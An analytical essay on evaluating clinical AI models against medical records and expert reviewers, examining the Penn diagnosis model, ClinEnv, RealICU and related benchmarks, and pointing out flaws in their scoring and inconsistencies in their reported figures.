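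Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*) ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, *k*) counts the ways of choosing *k* clinicians from 11. Voting turns 70% into 92%, and a larger group would come closer still to 100%.

Combining real doctors' answers produces a similar gain on suitable cases. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), which Streiffer and colleagues cite, pooled independent answers to 1,572 online teaching cases. Individuals had the intended diagnosis among their top three answers 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine had it among their combined top three 85.6% of the time. Groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. The cases had known answers, so the study measured correctness and not just conformity.

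*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that reproduces experts' choices in the same proportions cannot outperform the best expert when all of them face the same mix of cases, because its performance is their average. A model that always takes the most likely action acts as a majority vote and can outperform all of them. In the paper's chess experiments, models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at around 1500 when they nearly always chose the most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because their moves varied less, leaving fewer individual blunders to cancel out.

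For the Penn model, a 50% cut-off would work like a majority vote on each diagnosis, and a 25% cut-off like requiring one vote in four. The comparison is loose because Barnett and colleagues had several people judge the same case, while each Penn visit normally has one clinician's decision. The model pools decisions about different patients who look alike in the data. If a clinician ordered a scan for a good reason that nobody recorded, such as the patient looking grey and frightened, averaging treats that reason's effect on the decision as noise.

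### When everyone makes the same mistake

The jump from 70% to 92% depends on clinicians making errors independently. Suppose three-quarters of cases are straightforward, and each clinician gets 90% of them right. The rest contain a trap, and each clinician gets only 10% of those right. Average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of 11 clinicians gets almost all the straightforward cases right and almost all the trap cases wrong, for a total of about 75%. Adding more clinicians can't raise the total above that. On a trap case, a patient who sees one clinician has a 10% chance of getting the right answer, while a patient who relies on the vote has a chance of about 3 in 10,000.

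Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found that pooling the diagnoses of British general practitioners (GPs) can raise or lower accuracy. Taking the most common diagnosis in simulated groups improved accuracy overall. For GPs working without diagnostic software, it helped in 8 of 9 written cases but lowered accuracy in 5 of 12 cases where actors played the patients. Pooling generally did worse on harder cases, and it works less well when GPs make the same mistake than when they make different ones.

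Clinicians in one health system can easily make the same mistakes, because they use the same order menus, read the same charts and may have trained in the same programmes. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes how an early cue, such as a triage label or a colleague's first impression, can unduly influence later diagnosis. If one clinician wrongly records heart failure and five others carry the label forward, all six entries rest on one judgement. Because the Penn model relies so much on past diagnoses, it would easily predict a seventh entry and, like the copier in the 1,000-decision example, gain a mark for repeating the mistake.

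More data does not fix this. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a model was trained on 100 artificial experts who each knew only 20% of the facts. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly, but the simulation made every expert's errors independent, and the paper notes that real non-experts often share misconceptions. It also describes another way for a model to outperform the people it copies, which works if people contribute more on the subjects they know best.

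Streiffer and colleagues also tried copying better diagnosticians. They asked 437 clinicians to name colleagues skilled at diagnosis, received 93 replies, and fine-tuned a second model on visits to the 25 clinicians who ranked highest. It matched the records less well than the general model, with an equally weighted c-statistic for diagnoses of 0.823 compared with 0.896. We can't tell from this result whether the second model gives worse advice, because most of the test records came from other clinicians and included their mistakes.

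Some shared errors also affect some groups of patients more than others. Streiffer and colleagues name dementia, osteoporosis and depression as conditions where past practice may perpetuate disparities, and they want such patterns corrected rather than copied. But the training target does not distinguish patterns that reflect sound shared knowledge from those that reflect neglect, so someone has to tell them apart using knowledge from outside the records.

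### What the blinded reviewers could judge

To go beyond matching records, the researchers paid ten primary care clinicians to review 799 visits from the test year. For each visit, a reviewer studied the chart and saw one list of diagnoses and orders, chosen at random from the general model, the second model or the treating clinicians, without knowing its source. Reviewers marked each item they disagreed with and added any they thought missing. The visit's disagreement count was the total number of items marked or added. The researchers decided beforehand to call two sources equivalent if their average counts differed by less than one per visit.

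Both models passed on diagnoses. The general model's lists drew 0.31 more disagreements per visit than the clinicians' own (90% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.53). Both models failed on orders, where the general model drew 1.3 more disagreements per visit than the clinicians. It typically proposed six orders per visit, compared with the clinicians' four, which gave reviewers more to object to.

The pass on diagnoses is less impressive than it sounds. The clinicians' own lists had a median count of one, so the permitted difference was as large as the typical count. The confidence interval also excludes zero, which suggests that reviewers found the model's lists slightly worse. Because the model reproduces most recorded diagnoses, its lists must often have been nearly the same as the clinicians', and such lists will get similar ratings whether they are right or wrong.

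The review does show that practising clinicians find the model's diagnoses about as reasonable as those of their peers. Asking reviewers for missing items was sensible, because general impressions tend to overlook omissions. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) found that language models met 87.5 to 100% of the criteria for format and style but only 28.5 to 44.8% of those for reasoning and safety. Its authors suspect that all the answers would have seemed plausible in a simple preference rating. At Penn, reviewers typically added one diagnosis to a list, whether the list came from a model or from the treating clinicians. Either the records leave out conditions that clinicians knew about, or the clinicians missed some. In both cases, a model trained on the records learns to omit those conditions.

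The Penn study doesn't establish whether either list was right, because the reviewers had no confirmed diagnoses to check against. They worked from a chart that the treating clinicians had largely written. If nobody asked a patient about low mood, the clinician, the model and the reviewer all had no reason to list depression. The Bangkok panel saw both Watson's treatment and the clinicians', but each Penn reviewer saw only one list per visit, so the Penn study can't count the visits where the model caught something the clinician had missed.

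Streiffer and colleagues acknowledge that their review measured agreement with clinicians' judgement, not diagnostic accuracy, and they call for larger sets of expert-reviewed cases and data on long-term outcomes. Later records could supply some of this evidence. If the model suggests heart failure in March, the clinician omits it and a heart scan confirms it in June, the suggestion should count as correct, even though it would be marked wrong when scored against the March record.

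### From copied notes to treatment advice

The Penn model mostly proposes diagnoses and tests. Treatment is harder to check. Weisenthal considers a language model trained on medical notes, with the patient's history and findings as input and the clinician's plan as the target. Such a model would have a sophisticated command of medical vocabulary and, if the notes discussed trials, would seem to practise evidence-based medicine. Weisenthal calls this a facade, since the model would still only be imitating clinicians. A blinded review for plausibility would be poorly suited to telling such imitation from evidence-based practice. Streiffer and colleagues modelled their blinded review on the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person.

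Weisenthal proposes training the system on patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' decisions. For statins, developers could look ahead ten years in the notes to see who had a heart attack, who suffered side effects and how patients felt about both, then train the system to improve those results without straying too far from normal practice. This is difficult because clinicians who follow the same guideline treat similar patients alike. If nearly everyone above a certain risk gets a statin, the records contain few comparable patients who went without. Chatbot developers can test different replies on users to see which they prefer, but doing the same with statins would mean assigning patients to treatment at random, which is largely unethical outside clinical trials.

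## ClinEnv: marking agents against the orders in hospital records

The Penn model predicted what a clinician would record at a single visit. ClinEnv, which Lu and colleagues published in June 2026, marks agents on the series of decisions made during a hospital stay, many of them about treatment. A language model plays the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of a patient, and the answer key comes from the drugs, procedures and diagnoses in the patient's record. The best model earned about half the available marks for diagnoses and about a sixth for drugs and procedures. Lu and colleagues did not measure how a competent doctor would score, so we can't tell from these marks whether the model would treat patients badly.

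### Turning a stay into decisions

The benchmark covers 3,509 admissions from MIMIC-IV. For each one, a language model reads the discharge note, which doctors write at the end of a stay, and lists the decisions it describes. The model then searches the patient's timeline for the moment of each decision. The events logged since the previous decision form a stage, and the agent must make the decision at the end of it. In a final stage, the agent must give the diagnoses. Software copies the drug names and diagnosis codes in the answer key from the hospital's tables, so the language model selects the decisions but doesn't write the answers. This produces 9,297 stages and 26,043 decisions, of which 72% are diagnoses, 21% drugs and 7% procedures.

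The selection sometimes treats a drug already in the record as new. In one published example, the three decisions for a woman with chest pain and anaemia are a stomach endoscopy, iron tablets and the painkiller tramadol. The key lists tramadol as a new drug, but the nursing record already shows it in the first stage. The software skips an active drug only if it appears in the stretch of record just before the decision, and here that stretch began after the earlier tramadol entry. An agent that noticed the earlier tramadol and proposed adjusting it would score zero.

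### Questioning the record

The agent begins each stage without clinical data and must question four information agents, each a language model with access to part of the record:

- the patient agent describes symptoms and medical history in everyday language;
- the nurse agent reports vital signs, fluids and the drugs given;
- the laboratory agent returns the results of tests that the agent names;
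- the history agent supplies summaries of earlier admissions.

The agent can ask one question or order one test per turn, for up to 60 turns, before it submits its decisions. The software specifies exactly how many drugs, procedures and diagnoses to submit. Lu and colleagues do this so that the score doesn't depend on guesses about format. It also stops an agent from gaining marks by listing every plausible drug. But it reveals that the doctors acted at this point, so the agent never has to decide whether to act.

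The fixed number also causes a problem when a patient needs several things at once. In another published example, a patient has severe pain from a large collection of fluid beside the pancreas. Many such patients need both intravenous fluids and hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller. The agent and the record each have only one drug decision, and the score is zero because one lists the fluids and the other lists hydromorphone.

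Sensible test requests can also count against an agent. The woman with anaemia had small red blood cells, which suggest a lack of iron. The model asked for iron studies, the usual way to confirm this. Her record contained no result for these tests, and Lu and colleagues count such requests as waste in a separate score for laboratory costs.

After each stage, the software tells the agent what the doctors decided, and the next stage continues from those decisions. As in other replays, the scores therefore measure separate decisions rather than a plan.

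### Scoring a drug

The software pairs the agent's decisions with recorded ones of the same type in whatever way gives the most credit. For a drug, it first compares the action (start, stop, switch or adjust). If the actions differ, the score is zero, even for the same drug. If they match, credit depends on how closely the two drugs are related in the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which gives each drug a code that narrows from the part of the body it acts on to the exact substance.

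Suppose the doctors started ceftriaxone, an antibiotic with the code J01DD04, and the agent also chose to start a drug.

| Agent's drug | ATC code | Closest level in common | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | J01DD04 | Same drug | 1.0 |
| Cefotaxime | J01DD01 | Chemical subgroup | 0.8 |
| Cefazolin | J01DB04 | Pharmacological class | 0.6 |
| Levofloxacin | J01MA12 | Therapeutic group | 0.3 |
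| Fluconazole | J02AC01 | Anatomical group | 0.1 |
| Furosemide | C03CA01 | None | 0 |

When both sides adjust a drug but in opposite directions, the credit is halved. The score ignores the dose.

The high mark for cefotaxime is reasonable, because it is closely related to ceftriaxone and has similar uses. Levofloxacin's low mark is harder to justify, because it is a standard alternative for many patients with pneumonia and may be the better choice for someone with a severe allergy to ceftriaxone. Gentamicin belongs to the same therapeutic group and would also earn 0.3, although it is a poor treatment for most pneumonia when used alone. The classification shows how drugs are related, but not which would help this patient.

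Diagnoses and procedures have their own scale. Software converts the agent's text into a billing code and compares that code, together with all the broader categories above it, with the recorded code and its categories:

score = 2 × (number of items in common) ÷ (total number of items in both sets).

Two different codes under the same three categories score 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't represent the same closeness for diagnoses as for drugs.

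### What the models scored

GPT-5.4 had the highest overall F1 of the seven models, at 0.31. Because the agent submits as many items as the answer key contains, F1 here is roughly the average credit per decision. GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 on stages that asked only for diagnoses and 0.17 on management stages, which asked for drugs or procedures. It scored lowest on drugs, at 0.10. Its management score also fell during the hospital stay, from 0.21 at the first such stage to below 0.03 by the fourth.

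The diagnosis score may overstate how well the models diagnose. The most common diagnoses in the answer key include high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes, which an agent can often find in the patient's history. The Penn model similarly gained many of its marks by carrying old diagnoses forward.

Lu and colleagues conclude that clinical judgement limits the management scores, because agents that retrieved more of the record at a stage scored hardly any better (a correlation of 0.08). But they acknowledge that reasonable alternatives can count as misses. If that happens often, the low scores are weaker evidence about judgement than their conclusion suggests.

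ClinEnv's figures give some support to both explanations. Models chose the right action type for 53 to 73% of drug decisions, but 79% of the recorded decisions were to start a drug, so a program that always answered "start" would have done better than any of them. The models' lower scores look like a real weakness, although cases like the tramadol one may account for part of it.

Close substitutes, such as cefotaxime for ceftriaxone, explain little of the low drug score. GPT-5.4 chose the right action 56% of the time and averaged 0.097 for drugs, or about 0.17 per decision where the action was right. If it had always named a drug from the recorded drug's therapeutic group, the 0.17 would have been at least 0.3, so in many cases it must have proposed a different kind of drug. It may have missed the patient's main problem or treated another problem that also needed attention, as in the pancreas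 example, and the score would be the same in both cases.

### Low agreement, high adherence

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) marks the same drug orders against both the hospital record and guidelines. Its agent, Decision2Care, chooses from lists of named options and gives each a probability. On emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, the agent's orders matched the recorded drug classes with an F1 of only 40.3 out of 100. Yet in a guideline check, 88.2% of its drug decisions were rated adherent, compared with 81.4% for the care that the hospital documented on the first day.

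An agent can therefore match the record poorly while following guidelines at least as well as the doctors did. But the guideline check covered only seven diseases and only patients whom the agents had diagnosed correctly, and a language model did the marking. The doctors may also have had good reasons to depart from the guidelines, or may have given drugs missing from the first-day record.

Enoxaparin and heparin are both injections that prevent blood clots. When Bao and colleagues counted them as one class, Decision2Care's F1 score for matching the record rose from 40.3 to 50.7, while the highest score among three rival agents rose only from 40.2 to 40.3, which turned a near tie into a lead of about ten points. This weakens Lu and colleagues' argument that marking down reasonable alternatives doesn't affect how models compare on the same cases.

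Records can also be a poor guide to what clinicians thought. In a preliminary analysis of medication reviews in British general practice, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found that patients' drugs changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The researchers therefore had an experienced clinician review every case instead of taking the correct answers from coded records.

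### The missing second physician

Researchers could interpret ClinEnv's management score by giving the same stages to competent doctors who had not treated the patients. The doctors would question the same information agents and submit the same number of decisions. GPT-5.4's score of 0.17 would be poor if the doctors scored 0.6. If they scored 0.2, it would be close to the doctors' score, and most of the marks it lost would reflect differences between doctors.

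A French study of severe bleeding after childbirth shows how large those differences can be. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015) turned patient files into step-by-step written cases. Thirty obstetricians each managed four cases, two based on their own past patients and two on other obstetricians' patients. They weren't told the cases were real, and at least a year had usually passed since they had treated their own patients.

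| Agreement with the recorded care | Own past cases | Others' cases |
|---|---|---|
| Final treatment | 82% | 48% |
| Whole sequence of steps | 72% | 42% |

Although there were only five possible final treatments, the obstetricians agreed with another specialist's recorded choice about half the time. For example, in 15 of the other specialists' cases, the record showed tamponade, which stops the bleeding by applying pressure inside the womb. The obstetricians chose tamponade in 5 of these cases and embolisation, which blocks the arteries that supply the womb, in 9. Rousseau and colleagues deliberately did not judge which treatments were better, so the 48% figure measures variation, not error.

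The gap between 82% and 48% also suggests how many marks a model could gain just by learning the habits of the doctors behind the answer key. The exact figures don't carry over to ClinEnv, because the study had only 60 answers in each group and concerned an emergency where practice varied widely and was changing, while many hospital decisions are more routine. But ClinEnv's key contains 488 drugs, which leaves far more room for disagreement than five treatments do.

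Another test built on MIMIC-IV does include a comparison with physicians. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent that interviews a simulated patient and places orders in a virtual health record, on more than 500 emergency cases. They regard the recorded steps as one of many valid routes to a diagnosis. Some blood tests were part of routine panels, the choice between ultrasound and CT could depend on what was available, and doctors at the bedside knew things that nobody wrote down. They therefore had physicians work through the cases under the same constraints as MIRA, and compared both with the recorded tests, scans and procedures.

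Bao and colleagues report that four board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed 225 of 290 of these patients, or 77.6%. Without that figure, an agent that scored 78% might seem to fall well short of a doctor. *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*, from pharmaphorum, reports that MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was similar to the physicians' overall and better for some diseases, notably pancreatitis. But MIRA's cases cover eight diseases in the emergency department, so they don't show how doctors would score on ClinEnv's later treatment decisions, where models did worst.

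Clinical researchers already have methods for such a comparison. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* includes a reporting checklist that covers how researchers chose the patients and clinicians, what information the clinicians had and whether they judged independently. ClinEnv would need several doctors, because one doctor's score could reflect personal style, and some of them should answer the same cases twice. Their scores would show how much agreement to expect from a competent person, but not whether a model's disagreements were as sound as theirs.

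### Checking the record, or copying it more closely

Another remedy is to check the recorded decisions before using them. For *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two senior physicians reviewed real visits to general practitioners (GPs) and kept 2,428. They required a correct diagnosis and suitable treatment or, for patients the GP had referred to a specialist, a necessary referral to the right specialty. The agent can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer. A language model marks its diagnosis and treatment, and a separate score records whether it chose correctly between treating the patient locally and referring them.

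Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy of 16 models, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. The test set contained 284 patients to treat locally and 201 to refer, so a program that never referred anyone would have made the right choice 58.6% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat that figure, at 60.2%, and it missed 77.1% of the necessary referrals. Physicians had confirmed that these referrals were necessary, so missing them is stronger evidence of poor judgement than a mismatch with the recorded orders in ClinEnv, although the paper notes that referral norms differ between institutions. The treatment score is weaker evidence because a physician who approves the recorded treatment has not ruled out others, so an agent may still lose marks for a sound alternative.

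Chen, Liu and colleagues did not score whether an agent followed the GP's steps, because several ways of gathering evidence may be reasonable. Ren, Wang and colleagues did score this for DxEvolve, a diagnostic agent that saves lessons from past cases, in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026). On 400 patients with acute abdominal pain, they measured whether the agent requested a physical examination, how well its laboratory tests and scans matched the recorded ones, and whether it worked in a similar order. DxEvolve averaged 0.89 across these measures, against 0.68 for an earlier agent.

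Two of the four measures are easy to satisfy. Any request for a physical examination earns full marks on one, and any order of steps earns full marks on the other if the agent and the record share fewer than two types of investigation. DxEvolve had also saved lessons from other patients at the same hospital, so it may have learned what the doctors there usually order. Ren and colleagues present the match as a sign that the agent investigates patients in a clinically sensible way. Their separate guideline score, on which DxEvolve also beat the earlier agent, is better evidence for that because it doesn't depend on what the doctors ordered.

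### The same patient, five times

Most of these scores treat an agent's decision as fixed, but a language model can respond differently to the same case. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used two small models to run 50 tasks from MedAgentBench five times each with identical inputs. In MedAgentBench, agents place orders in a simulated health record. The researchers compared the orders as well as the pass or fail marks.

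With randomness set to a moderate level, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of those tasks it placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in 28 it changed the content, such as the test, the recorded value or the dose. With almost no randomness, its orders still differed between runs in 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any.

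The pass or fail mark often hid these changes. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the model failed all five times but in different ways. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no task that a model passed every time while changing what it ordered, so their results show that weak models fail inconsistently but give no evidence that capable models vary their orders when they pass. They warn that the rates may not apply to other models.

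Stronger agents can have very steady average scores. Decision2Care's diagnostic accuracy, for example, stayed between 85.9% and 87.0% over five runs. But a steady average is weak evidence that an agent makes the same individual decisions each time. If an agent tossed a coin at each of ClinEnv's 9,297 stages to decide whether to match the record, its total would be within about one point of 50% in 19 runs out of 20, although about half its decisions would change from one run to the next.

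Some changes between runs may not matter to the patient. An agent that prescribes ceftriaxone on one run and levofloxacin on the next would score 1.0 and then 0.3 in ClinEnv, even if both drugs suited the patient equally well. Repeated runs can reveal the change, but someone with clinical knowledge has to judge whether it is harmful. Doctors aren't perfectly consistent either; the French obstetricians chose a different final treatment in 18% of their own past cases, partly because practice had changed in the meantime.

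## RealICU: marking agents against doctors who know how the stay went

ClinEnv treats the clinicians' orders as correct by definition. In RealICU, which Shen and colleagues released in May 2026, senior intensive care physicians first read a patient's whole stay, including how it ended, and judge what the treating clinicians did at selected moments. The agent sees only the record up to each moment and earns marks for agreeing with the reviewers. The reviewers approved of most of the actions they judged, so the answer key for treatment still seems to consist almost entirely of recorded actions, although Shen and colleagues present RealICU as a test of clinical correctness that goes beyond behavioural imitation. The physicians also wrote a separate list of actions that would be dangerous for each patient, and that list differs much more from the record.

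### Half an hour at a time

The benchmark uses 94 stays in intensive care units (ICUs) from MIMIC-IV, each from a different patient. Shen and colleagues balanced the stays by outcome and length (under or over 96 hours), so deaths and long stays are probably more common than in an ordinary unit. They cut each stay into half-hour windows and chose about ten per stay, 930 in all. They drew four-fifths of these from windows in which at least half of the logged events were staff actions, so quiet periods, when the best decision may be to wait, are scarce.

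More than 30 clinicians helped to choose four tasks for each window:

- patient status: say whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating;
- acute problems: list the problems that need active management now;
- recommended actions: propose up to five steps likely to help within the next hour;
- red flags: list actions that a reasonable clinician might consider but that would harm this patient.

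In the main tests the agent performs only the first three tasks. The physicians' red flags serve as a check on its recommended actions.

At least two of five senior ICU physicians labelled each window independently, and Shen and colleagues kept only the labels they agreed on. Agreement was nearly perfect for patient status (0.985) and lowest for actions (0.826). The filter removed 130 of 2,328 action labels and 162 of 1,220 red flags. This makes the answer key more reliable but drops some of the contested decisions, where an agent's judgement would be most interesting.

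Five physicians could not label every half hour of 94 long stays, so Shen and colleagues built Oracle to label the rest. Oracle is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the full record of the stay and instructions to judge it as the physicians did. It labelled 11,862 windows from the same patients. Shen and colleagues call the physicians' set RealICU-Gold and Oracle's set RealICU-Scale.

### Hits, recall and harmful suggestions

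The agent and the physicians both write in free text, so software matches their phrases by meaning. PubMedBERT, a language model trained on medical papers, turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and two phrases count as a match when their lists are similar enough.

Hit@5 is the share of windows in which at least one of the agent's top five suggestions matches an item in the key. Recall@5 is the share of the key's items that the five suggestions cover. Suppose the key for a window contains four actions: start an antibiotic, raise the dose of a blood pressure drug, lighten the sedation and drain fluid from the chest. If the agent's five suggestions cover two of these, the window counts as a hit and its recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.

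The harmful recommendation rate is the share of suggestions that match a red flag. Shen and colleagues calculate it for each stay and then average over the stays:

rate = (1 ÷ number of stays) × Σ over stays (flagged suggestions ÷ all suggestions).

If 2 of an agent's 50 suggestions match a red flag in one stay and 5 of 10 do in another, its rate averages the two stays: (4% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 27%. Yet only 7 of its 60 suggestions, about 12%, matched a red flag.

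### How the physicians rated the recorded care

Before any agent took the test, the physicians rated 2,196 recorded actions. They judged 72.45% best practice, 22.36% acceptable and 5.19% (about 114 actions) potentially harmful. The clinicians in the thousand-decision example at the start erred twice as often.

For these patients, then, an answer key made of raw recorded actions would have contained relatively few that experts considered dangerous. Removing them is worthwhile but can't change an agent's score by much.

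The ratings are a limited measure of care. They cover only what the clinicians did, so they leave out harm from omissions, such as failing to give a drug the patient needed. The reviewers also read each action before rating it, which may have made them more accepting than if they had first written down their own plan. "Acceptable" is a low bar, since a physician can accept an order she would not have given herself. Knowing the outcome may also have made some ratings harsher or more lenient.

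### How much of the key is still the record

The key for recommended actions contains the recorded actions that the physicians rated acceptable or better, plus any that the clinicians missed and the physicians added. About 2,082 recorded actions met that standard, and Shen and colleagues report 2,198 action labels in the final set. If these counts describe the same set, about 95% of the key consists of actions the clinicians took. But the total of 2,198 is also very close to the 2,196 actions that the physicians rated. If it mostly counts those actions again, the physicians added almost none of their own.

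Before the agent makes its recommendations, Shen and colleagues hide the actions recorded in that window "to prevent label leakage", so the agent's task is largely to guess the hidden actions. An agent that guessed them all would recover about 95% of the answer key, apart from a few windows with more than five actions. The best agent in the paper recovered 53%.

On the larger set, the answer key may contain only recorded actions. Oracle's published prompt includes instructions to rate each action taken during the window and to list actions to avoid, but none to list actions the clinicians missed.

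RealICU deals with bad actions in the record, because an agent no longer gains a mark by repeating an order that the reviewers considered harmful. It does much less about missing alternatives. An agent that proposes a different but equally suitable drug earns the mark only if the matching software rates the two phrases as similar, so knowing local habits still helps, as it does in ClinEnv.

The red flags are different because the physicians wrote them separately, rather than deriving them from the actions they had rated harmful. A red flag can name something the clinicians did, avoided or never considered. An agent that copies a common but dangerous habit can therefore lose marks for it.

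### What the agents scored

Shen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and gave each model the patient's history in four ways. The first three were the whole record so far, only the current half hour, and the current half hour with five similar earlier windows (retrieval). The fourth was their own system, ICU-Evo, which keeps a structured memory of recent events, trends, turning points, summaries of the stay and hypotheses about the patient. The table gives the published Hit@5 for recommended actions on the physicians' set.

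| History supplied | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record so far | 25.9% | 40.4% | 32.9% |
| Current half hour | 39.5% | 38.0% | 35.2% |
| Retrieval | 49.6% | 48.0% | 45.3% |
| ICU-Evo | 67.6% | 67.6% | 52.6% |

ICU-Evo's clearest success was in naming acute problems. Its Hit@5 was 82.3% with Gemini and 86.7% with GPT-5.4, compared with about 60% for retrieval with either model. With Gemini, it also led in all five disease groups the paper reports separately. Much of this gain seems to come from having a summary of the stay. When Shen and colleagues gave Gemini only the data from the current half hour, it scored 45.9%, and adding a summary raised this to 73.2%.

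The agents did badly on patient status. The best, ICU-Evo with Gemini, was right in 45.9% of windows, but the physicians had labelled 63.0% of windows "stable", so a program that always answered "stable" would have been right more often. On the paper's other status score, which gives the three answers equal weight, that program would get about 26%, compared with 36.5% for ICU-Evo with Gemini. The agents' instructions also let them answer that the data were insufficient. None of the physicians' final labels was "insufficient data", so a cautious agent may have lost marks each time it gave that answer.

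Shen and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between the scores may be chance.

### The woman with high sodium

One published case shows what a red flag can catch. A 55-year-old woman was on her eighth day in intensive care after a severe bleed around the brain. The pressure inside her skull had peaked above 40 mmHg, and her doctors had treated it with a drain, the sedative propofol, and mannitol, which draws water from the brain into the blood. The latest reading was 21 mmHg. By then her blood sodium had risen to 155, well above normal, and her blood was dangerously concentrated.

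More mannitol would have concentrated it further. The physicians therefore flagged routine use of mannitol or strong salt solution as dangerous, and allowed a dose only as a last resort if the swelling began to force her brain out of place. ICU-Evo's second suggestion was mannitol or 3% salt solution whenever the pressure stayed above 20 to 22.

This is a fair mark against the agent, but a test of imitation could easily miss it, because mannitol was already part of this woman's recorded treatment and a system that continued familiar treatment would propose it again. The objection rested on her current blood results, so it didn't depend on knowing how she fared later. Shen and colleagues trace the mistake to ICU-Evo's memory. One stored hypothesis called for "aggressive, anticipatory" treatment of the pressure, while the system's record of trends contained no sodium values that might have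 weighed against it. The fault may therefore lie more in what the memory kept than in the model's knowledge of mannitol.

The answer key for recommended actions in the same window is much less convincing. It lists temperature management and monitoring of the patient's respiratory secretions, both of which appear almost word for word in the nursing entries for that half hour. ICU-Evo first suggested an urgent consultation with neurosurgery and neurocritical care specialists. This seems an obvious step, since the physicians' list of problems included pressure in the skull that resisted treatment and a brain close to being forced out of place. But the suggestion received no credit, and neither did a conversation about the goals of her care. The only suggestion counted as a match was to support her blood pressure with norepinephrine, which corresponds to neither action in the published key. Either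 the paper printed only part of the key or the software matched too loosely.

### Harm rates that don't add up

The paper reports that up to 47.3% of an agent's recommendations were potentially harmful. This is the overall rate for ICU-Evo with GPT-5.4, and the rate with Gemini is 30.0%. Neither rate is consistent with the paper's breakdown by disease.

The breakdown covers five patient groups: heart and circulatory disease, severe infection, injury or poisoning, lung disease, and digestive or liver disease. They account for 77 of the 94 stays. In these groups, ICU-Evo's harmful recommendation rate runs from 8.9% to 12.0% with Gemini and from 10.4% to 18.2% with GPT-5.4. Because the overall rate is an average over stays, it could be at most 26.0% with Gemini and 29.8% with GPT-5.4, even if every suggestion in the other 17 stays had matched a red flag. Both published overall rates are higher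 than these limits.

The table compares the published overall rates with an average over the five disease groups, weighted by number of stays, and with the rates on Oracle's larger set.

| Agent | Overall, physicians' set | Average of five disease groups | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, retrieval | 21.6% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini, ICU-Evo | 30.0% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4, retrieval | 23.4% | 13.1% | 9.6% |
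| GPT-5.4, ICU-Evo | 47.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3, retrieval | 9.5% | 9.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3, ICU-Evo | 11.7% | 12.2% | 29.2% |

Qwen's overall rates are consistent with its rates by disease group, which suggests that Shen and colleagues calculated the other two models' overall rates differently. Qwen looked safest before, but on the larger set it has by far the highest rates. A real difference between the models would be unlikely to reverse like this when the patients are the same.

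Shen and colleagues also sorted the flagged suggestions from ICU-Evo with GPT-5.4 by type. They counted 394, and the largest group, 135, concerned blood pressure and circulation. If the agent made five suggestions in each of the 930 windows, 394 would be 8.5% of the total, not the published 47.3%. For 394 to be 47.3%, the agent must have made only about 830 suggestions, fewer than one per window, but the published examples show four or five. The published figure may instead be the share of windows with at least one flagged suggestion. This is a guess, and the match isn't exact, since 394 is 42% of 930.

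Another comparison raises the same doubt. When Shen and colleagues removed any one of the five parts of ICU-Evo's memory, Gemini's rate of harmful recommendations fell from 30.0% to between 8.7% and 9.9%. It's hard to see why removing any one part would cut the rate by about two-thirds. If the complete system's true rate was about 10%, the removals would have made little difference.

The published Hit@5 of 67.6% for ICU-Evo with Gemini also looks wrong. Both it and the Recall@5 of 53.4% are identical to GPT-5.4's. These figures fit GPT-5.4's results by disease but not Gemini's, whose Hit@5 is below 60% in every disease group. Gemini's disease results average about 55% for Hit@5 and 34% for Recall@5, close to its scores on the larger set. Someone may have copied GPT-5.4's figures into Gemini's row.

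The revised paper of 24 November 2026 repeats the headline figures that Shen and colleagues posted on their project page in May, and it still covers only the three original models. They also write on the page that higher recall can increase unsafe recommendations "by up to 47.3%", but 47.3% is the published rate, not an increase. Until a correction appears, a rate of about 10 to 14% for ICU-Evo on the physicians' set fits more of the published evidence. At that rate, a doctor who received five suggestions would still see a flagged one about half the time.

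### How well the software spots a red flag

Even the lower rates depend on the matching software. Shen and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of phrases that an intensive care specialist had labelled, half of them true matches. The software found 92% of the true matches and reported no false ones.

A test on fifty non-matching pairs is too small to rule out a problem with false matches. The key holds slightly more than one red flag per window, so checking five suggestions in each of 930 windows takes about 5,300 comparisons. If the software wrongly matched 3% of unrelated pairs, it would still have about a one in five chance of passing the test without a mistake, and it would produce about 160 false alarms in the benchmark.

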